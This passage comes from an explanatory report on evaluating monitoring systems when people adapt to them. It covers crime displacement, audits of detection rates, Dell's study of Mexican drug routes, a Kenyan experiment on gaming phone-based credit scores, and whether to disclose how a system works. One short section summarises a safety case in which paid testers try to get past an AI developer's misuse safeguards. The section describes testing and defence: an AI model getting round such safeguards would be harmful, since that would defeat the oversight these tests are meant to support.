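| Share of streets patrolled | Crimes per patrolled street | Crimes per unpatrolled street | Neighbourhood average |
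|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 7 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 80% | 7 | 14 | 8.4 |

Comparing patrolled and unpatrolled streets within the same neighbourhood would suggest that patrols cut crime by 42 per cent at half coverage and 50 per cent at 80 per cent coverage. Average crime across the whole neighbourhood fell by only 5 and 16 per cent. Unpatrolled streets had 10 crimes in neighbourhoods without patrols, 12 at half coverage and 14 at 80 per cent coverage, and these increases measure the displacement. The table also shows that wider coverage worked better. At half coverage, two-thirds of the crimes that left patrolled streets moved to unpatrolled ones, compared with a third at 80 per cent coverage.

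*Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) notes that the simpler designs are special cases of this one. Randomising streets within every neighbourhood gives all neighbourhoods the same share, and randomising whole neighbourhoods gives each a share of 0 or 100 per cent.

*Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2020) describes a trial of health insurance in India that used this method. The trial assigned 436 villages to have 90, 70 or 50 per cent of their study households offered enrolment. No village had a share of zero, so the trial could measure the effect of offering enrolment to more of a household's neighbours, but not the effect of going from none to some. The method also assumes that nothing spills over between villages. That may be reasonable for health insurance, but it is less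 so for street crime, because a pickpocket can move to another neighbourhood.

*Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2018) proves that measuring spillover takes away some of a trial's statistical power to measure the average effect. If researchers divided the 126 neighbourhoods above into three groups of 42 instead of two groups of 63, the smallest difference they could reliably detect between two groups would rise from 0.5 crimes per street to about 0.6. A World Bank blog post about software for planning these trials warns that finding the best split is more complicated than making the groups equal.

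### Estimating the detection rate after deployment

All of these designs compare incident counts, so they can fail if monitoring changes the share of incidents that people or machines record. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate the detection rate again after deployment, when people have had time to adapt.

A random audit checks a sample of the cases in which the system found nothing. Suppose a camera photographs a million vehicles and correctly identifies 1,000 offenders. Reviewers then check 10,000 of the other pictures, chosen at random, and find five more offenders. That suggests the camera missed about 500, so its detection rate would be 1,000 out of 1,500, or 67 per cent. But with only five cases, any rate from about 46 to 86 per cent is plausible. If the reviewers checked 100,000 pictures and found 50 offenders, the range would narrow to between 60 and 73 per cent.

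The auditors must also be able to find what the system missed. If a phone is outside the picture, looking at the picture again won't help, but an observer on a bridge might see it. The mystery shoppers in Chile had this advantage over the inspectors because vendors would sell them hake that wasn't on display.

Evaluators can also plant test cases and count how many the system detects, as the Cambridge researchers did with actors in Essex. For a road camera, they could have drivers in parked cars hold phones, some openly and some low down. If the camera detects 80 per cent of the phones held openly and 10 per cent of those held low, as in the earlier examples, its overall detection rate falls from 66 to 24 per cent as the share of real offenders who hide their phones rises from a fifth to four-fifths. Planted cases can't show how many people have started hiding, or test a hiding method the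 evaluators haven't thought of.

Victim surveys can reveal crimes that never reached the police. In Bogotá, victims of any crime except homicide had to go to one of 19 police stations to file a report. In *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?* (2017), Blattman, Green and colleagues surveyed about 24,000 people and estimated that official statistics recorded about a fifth of all crimes.

A low recording rate doesn't bias the percentage change in crime if the rate stays the same. But if crime falls by 10 per cent while extra patrols encourage people to report more, raising the share recorded from 20 to 22 per cent, recorded crime falls by only 1 per cent. The Bogotá survey found no sign that the extra policing had affected recording in this way, which makes the trial's crime figures more trustworthy. Surveys work less well for frauds that victims never notice, and they don't work for offences without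 a victim.

Physical harm, such as deaths and hospital admissions, is harder for people to hide. But harm usually has many causes, so a fall in one of them is hard to detect. If phones cause 5 per cent of crashes and phone use falls by 30 per cent, total crashes should fall by about 1.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that, an evaluator would need roughly 70,000 crashes in each period, before and after the change. An evaluator who counted only crashes in which investigators found that the driver was using a phone would need far fewer, provided that investigators looked equally hard in both periods.

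If two detectors cover the same place, each can be checked against the other. Suppose a camera records 140 offenders and roadside observers record 70, including 28 whom the camera also recorded. The camera detected 40 per cent of the offenders the observers recorded, so its 140 imply about 350 offenders in total.

This works only if the offenders one detector misses are no harder than others for the other detector to find. Suppose, as in the earlier example of 1,000 incidents, that the camera records 120 of 150 phones held openly and 20 of 200 held low. If the observers can see only the phones held openly and record 75 of them, the camera will have recorded about 60 of those 75. The evaluator would calculate a detection rate of 80 per cent and a total of 175 offenders, half the true number. The second detector should therefore work differently from the first, because another camera at the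 same angle would probably miss the same people.

### Reporting a range

Sometimes nobody can estimate the new detection rate well. The evaluator can still report the range of reductions that fit what is known. Suppose a system recorded 600 incidents a month before people adapted, when audits showed a detection rate of 60 per cent, so there were about 1,000 actual incidents. It now records 300. What this implies depends on the current detection rate:

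| Current detection rate | Actual incidents now | Change since before |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 300 or more | A fall of up to 70%, no change or a rise |
| Between 30% and 60% | 500 to 1,000 | A fall of 0 to 50% |
| Between 45% and 60% | 500 to 667 | A fall of 33 to 50% |

The reduction disappears if the detection rate has dropped to 30 per cent. This break-even rate is worth reporting because readers who don't know how much people have adapted can still judge whether it's plausible that the system now detects only half the share of incidents it did before. An audit that rules out any rate below 45 per cent would establish that incidents in view fell by at least a third.

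These ranges come from not knowing the detection rate, so recording more months with the same system wouldn't narrow them. Chance adds a further margin of error at each end.

Displacement widens the range further. If counts in the surrounding area suggest that between 0 and 100 incidents a month moved there, the estimated fall widens from 33 to 50 per cent to 23 to 50 per cent. The lower figure is based on a detection rate of 45 per cent and 100 displaced incidents, and the upper one on a rate of 60 per cent and no displacement. Both are correct only if nothing moved beyond the surrounding area. If evaluators publish these assumptions with the range, others can recalculate it when a better audit or a wider count becomes available.

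## How to anticipate the response before deployment

Evaluators often have to report a wide range because nobody collected the right data before launch. Victoria had no baseline figures for crashes linked to phones or seatbelts, for example, and a later audit can't supply them. Planners can avoid much of this by working out beforehand what people are likely to do:

1. List the ways in which people could get round the system.
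2. Estimate what each one would cost them.
3. Predict how many will stop, move, hide or carry on.
4. Choose outcome measures that cover the places and methods people are likely to switch to.
5. Write the predictions down before launch.

Suppose a city plans to install a phone-detection camera on a road where drivers make 1,000 illegal calls a month. Drivers passing through make 400 of these calls, and local drivers make the rest. As in the earlier examples, the camera catches 80 per cent of phones held openly and 10 per cent of those held low, and the fine is $100. Drivers could also take a parallel road. Journey times suggest that this detour would cost drivers passing through about $15 and local drivers about $60. The planners guess that holding the phone low costs a driver $20 in effort, on top of an expected fine of $10. They assume that in both groups half of the calls are worth $10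 to the driver and half are worth $40.

Drivers give up the $10 calls, because every way of making them costs more than that. Through drivers make their other 200 calls from the parallel road, and local drivers make their other 300 with the phone held low. The planners are least sure about the cost of hiding, so they try other values:

| Cost of hiding | Stop | Move | Hide | Expected camera records |
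|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 50 |
| $20 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 30 |
| $35 | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

If nobody reacted, the camera would record 800 calls. Recorded calls fall by more than 90 per cent in all three rows, but actual phone use falls by 50 per cent in two rows and 80 per cent in the other. To learn which row matches its drivers' behaviour, the city would have to count phone use on the parallel road and post observers who can see into drivers' laps. Both counts need to start before the camera goes up.

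A real prediction would also account for drivers who never notice the camera. The planners will probably miss some of the ways drivers could respond, such as waiting for a red light to make the call, so at least one measure should be broad enough to detect responses they didn't predict. They could use phone-related crashes across the city.

Writing the predictions down matters because officials can explain almost any result afterwards. They can say the camera is catching people if it records more offences, or deterring them if it records fewer. A useful prediction includes numbers, places, dates and the result that would show it to be wrong.

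### Forecasting drug routes in Mexico

Such forecasts can work even for people who try hard to hide. Mexico's federal government, led by the National Action Party (PAN), cracked down on drug trafficking starting in late 2006, with help from the party's mayors. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, modelled where the traffic would go next.

In the simplest version of the model, traffickers drive the shortest route from the places that produce drugs to a US border crossing or a port. When a PAN mayor takes office after a narrow win, the model closes that municipality to traffickers and recalculates the shortest routes. Dell used only close elections because their results are nearly random, so a link between routes and crime is unlikely to come from a regional trend that affected both.

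Dell tested the forecast against drug seizures, which she had not used to predict these routes. When a municipality gained a predicted route, the monthly chance of a seizure of Mexican-produced drugs rose from 5.4 to 7 per cent, and the value of the drugs seized rose by about 18 per cent. The monthly chance of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8 to 6.2 per cent.

Seizures of cocaine, which enters Mexico elsewhere and mostly travels by other roads, didn't change in the municipalities along the new routes. They should have if police were just searching harder there. Dell also ran 1,000 simulations that closed randomly chosen municipalities. The real estimate for the value of seizures was more than three standard deviations above the average estimate from the simulations.

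The simpler forecast that drugs would move to neighboring municipalities failed. Neither seizures nor violence rose significantly there, so an evaluator who looked for displacement only in those municipalities would probably have missed it.

When Dell extended the analysis to elections up to 2010, the rise in the value of seizures was no longer statistically significant. The work was also retrospective, so it shows only that a model could have predicted the new routes. And Dell couldn't estimate what share of the drugs had moved, because nobody knew how much had travelled along each route before or what share the police seized. A forecast like this is more useful for deciding where to measure than for predicting how much displacement there will be.

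### Paying people in Kenya to change how they use their phones

How hard a behaviour is to change is usually the most difficult thing to measure. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured it by paying people to change. Many Kenyans borrow small sums from lenders whose software scores them on how they use their phones, and some borrowers learn which habits raise their credit limit. The researchers built an app that worked similarly and recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi to install it.

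In the first stage, the app offered people money for one behaviour at a time, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call that week. The researchers randomised both the behaviour and the amount. They assumed that each further change is harder than the last, which leads to a simple formula:

*change in behaviour = payment per action ÷ cost of changing it*

The estimated cost was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. If paid one cent per extra text or call, a typical person would therefore send about 29 more texts a week but make only two more calls.

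People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences are the main reason a scoring system becomes less accurate. If everyone sent 20 extra texts, the software could subtract 20 from each total. But if some people sent 40 extra and others sent none, a high total could come from someone who normally texts a lot or from someone who wants the reward.

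The researchers then trained two kinds of rule to guess people's characteristics, such as whether they had a high income. The standard rule was designed to fit how people behaved when no reward was at stake. The robust rule was designed to fit best after people had responded to it, given the measured costs. This approach applies the theory of strategic classification. To guess income, the standard rule deducted 0.4 cents for every text sent, while the robust rule deducted only 0.1 cents because people can easily change how many texts they send. Both rules added more than half a cent for every call made.

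In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as having a certain characteristic, such as high income or intelligence. Some people saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for working out their reward. The table gives the typical gap between what a rule paid and what it should have paid, averaged over all the characteristics.

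| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward at stake | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people knew the formula, the robust formula's error was 11 per cent lower than the standard formula's (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance. Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23 per cent, while replacing the secret standard formula with a disclosed robust one raised the error by only 9.3 per cent.

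The costs from the first stage implied an increase of 9.8 per cent for that replacement, which is very close to the actual figure. They were a much poorer guide to the standard rule, implying an error of $7.78 after disclosure when the actual error was $4.64. The method therefore correctly predicted which rule would perform better after disclosure, but greatly overestimated the other rule's error. The researchers also finished refining their model after the experiment, so they had not recorded the 9.8 per cent as a prediction beforehand.

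*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) had a plan registered in advance, and its online appendix lists the departures from it. One was to favour characteristics for which the two rules differed noticeably, so the gain from a robust rule may be smaller in a typical case. Readers know this because they can compare the study with its plan.

Asking people to guess how hard each behavior is to change is cheaper than measuring it. The researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers, whose guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. They guessed that calls were about 1.4 times as hard to change as texts, but the measured ratio was about 14. Even so, in simulations, a rule for predicting income based on these guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the measurements gave, though a rule for predicting intelligence achieved none.

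The usual alternative to anticipating the response is retraining. In simulations with the measured costs, a standard rule took about four rounds of retraining to perform nearly as well as the robust rule, and then got worse again.

Monitoring differs from this experiment in some ways. The participants wanted the app to pick them out, and they couldn't move their phone use elsewhere. Researchers also can't pay drivers to hide their phones in traffic, though they could pay them to do it in a parked car or a simulator.

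### Pilots that give people a reason to adapt

A pilot can show that the equipment works and still reveal nothing about how people will respond. For that, some of the participants have to know how the system works. Suppose a company plans to check expense claims with software. It tells a random half of its staff what the software looks for, and has accountants check a random sample of claims from both halves by hand. Scaled up to all claims, the results are:

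| | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 70 |
| False claims flagged | 80 | 28 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% |

The software detected 65 per cent fewer false claims among people who were told about it than among those who were not. The actual reduction was 30 per cent, and the detection rate halved. If colleagues pass on what they know, the two groups will look too similar, so the company would do better to randomise whole offices rather than individuals.

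The pilot also has to last long enough for people to adapt. Fish vendors in Chile needed several inspections to become good at hiding hake, and a scheme to get nurses in Rajasthan to come to work looked like a success for its first six months. The company could continue the pilot until the detection rate among the staff it told stops falling, instead of fixing an end date.

Paid testers can speed this up. A tester on a flat fee has little reason to continue after a few failures, so the company should pay for each false claim that gets through. It should also give testers as much time and information as a determined employee would have. Testers show which methods work and how much effort they take, but the company also needs ordinary participants to find out how many employees would make that effort.

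A small pilot can understate the displacement that a full programme would cause. Suppose finding a way round the road cameras takes effort worth $50 and then saves a driver $5 a trip. A driver who passes the single pilot camera on six trips would save only $30, so they won't look for a way round it. With cameras on every main road, the same driver might pass them on 40 trips and save $200. A larger population also contains more people who will find a weakness. If one person in 1,000 would find it, a pilot with 200 people has an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A launch to 20,000 people is almost certain to include one, and everyone else can then copy the method.

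A pilot can also overstate displacement, because it leaves more alternatives open than full deployment would. Drivers can avoid a single camera by taking the next road, but if all the main roads have cameras, the detour may be too long to be worth it. Alternatives can also fill up, as when a street corner has room for five displaced drug dealers but not for 50. Dell allows for this in a second version of the trafficking model, in which a border crossing becomes more costly as more drugs pass through it.

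These errors won't reliably cancel out. The best precaution is to give at least one area the full planned coverage, and to make that area large enough to contain most people's alternatives.

### Safeguards against AI misuse

AI developers face the same problem of scale when they test safeguards against misuse. They can set out their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025, quoting a British defence standard). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer. The developer pays testers to get past the safeguards and records how long they need. Experts estimate how much time would-be misusers are willing to spend, and the developer combines the two to estimate the remaining risk. Testing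 continues after launch, because many more people can then look for weaknesses and share them. If the estimated risk approaches a limit set in advance, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it contains no measurements from a real system. It also covers only the risk that one AI assistant adds, so it wouldn't show how many people had switched to another company's model.

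### How much displacement a programme can afford

Planners don't always need a precise prediction. Suppose a programme costs $30,000 and prevents 600 incidents at the monitored sites, each of which would have done $100 of harm:

*net benefit = 600 × $100 × (1 − share displaced) − $30,000*

With no displacement, the programme gains $30,000. It has to prevent 300 incidents overall to cover its cost, so it gains money only if fewer than half of the 600 incidents are displaced. If the planners expect 10 to 30 per cent to be displaced, they can go ahead without a more precise estimate.

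The 600 has to be a fall in actual incidents. If people hid 150 of them, the programme prevented only 450 on site, and it breaks even when a third of those are displaced. Displaced incidents may also do more or less harm than the original ones. If each did $125 of harm, perhaps because drivers had moved to a road with more pedestrians, the programme would break even with 40 per cent of the original 600 displaced, rather than 50 per cent. If each did only $50 of harm, it would break even with all 600 displaced.

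The same calculation can be used to value a pilot. Suppose the planners think that displacement will be either 20 or 80 per cent, with equal probability. The programme would gain $18,000 at 20 per cent and lose $18,000 at 80 per cent, so its average gain is zero. A pilot that revealed the true figure would let them launch only if displacement were 20 per cent, for an average gain of $9,000. They should pay up to $9,000 for such a pilot, and less for one that might give the wrong figure.

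### What to disclose and what to keep secret

Authorities can slow people's adaptation by not disclosing how a system works. In Kenya, participants who didn't know the formula often guessed wrong. Only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4 per cent among those who saw the formula. But each offer lasted only a week, which left little time to work it out.

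With more time, people can work out a secret rule. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a swindler who spent several months testing a lender's software with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Secrets also leak through the people who run a system. An earlier version of the Kenyan paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), mentions a Colombian formula for deciding who qualified for a public programme. After local officials learned the formula, the manipulation came to the equivalent of 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

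Secrecy also harms people who have done nothing wrong. They can't be sure they are complying with a rule they don't know, and may avoid things that are allowed, as the people with ankle monitors in China did. Anyone the system wrongly flags will find it hard to object, and outsiders can't check whether it flags some groups more than others. Some disclosure may be a legal duty. Björkegren and colleagues point to the EU's data protection law, which requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

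An authority can meet most of these objections without publishing everything. Honest drivers need to know that there are cameras, what counts as an offence, what the fine is and how to challenge it, but not which road the camera will be on tomorrow. The authority can publish locations and error rates afterwards, and let an independent auditor see the current locations in confidence. Telling people that the cameras exist also helps to deter offences, as with hidden car trackers.

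Deciding whether to disclose what the software looks for is harder. A road camera looks for the offence itself, so a driver who knows that it detects phone use can avoid a fine by putting the phone away. The driver could also hide the phone, but most drivers would think of that without being told. An AI-text detector looks for features such as predictable wording, which aren't wrong in themselves. Disclosing these features tells cheats exactly what to change, but honest students have the most need to know, because the detector can flag them for the way they write.

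The Kenyan results suggest that relying more on signals that are hard to fake could reduce this conflict. The robust rule's error was 8 cents higher than the standard rule's when nobody had a reason to adapt, and 51 cents lower when everyone knew the formula. Developers who still prefer secrecy can estimate how the system would perform if the formula became known, and decide before launch whether it would still be worth running.
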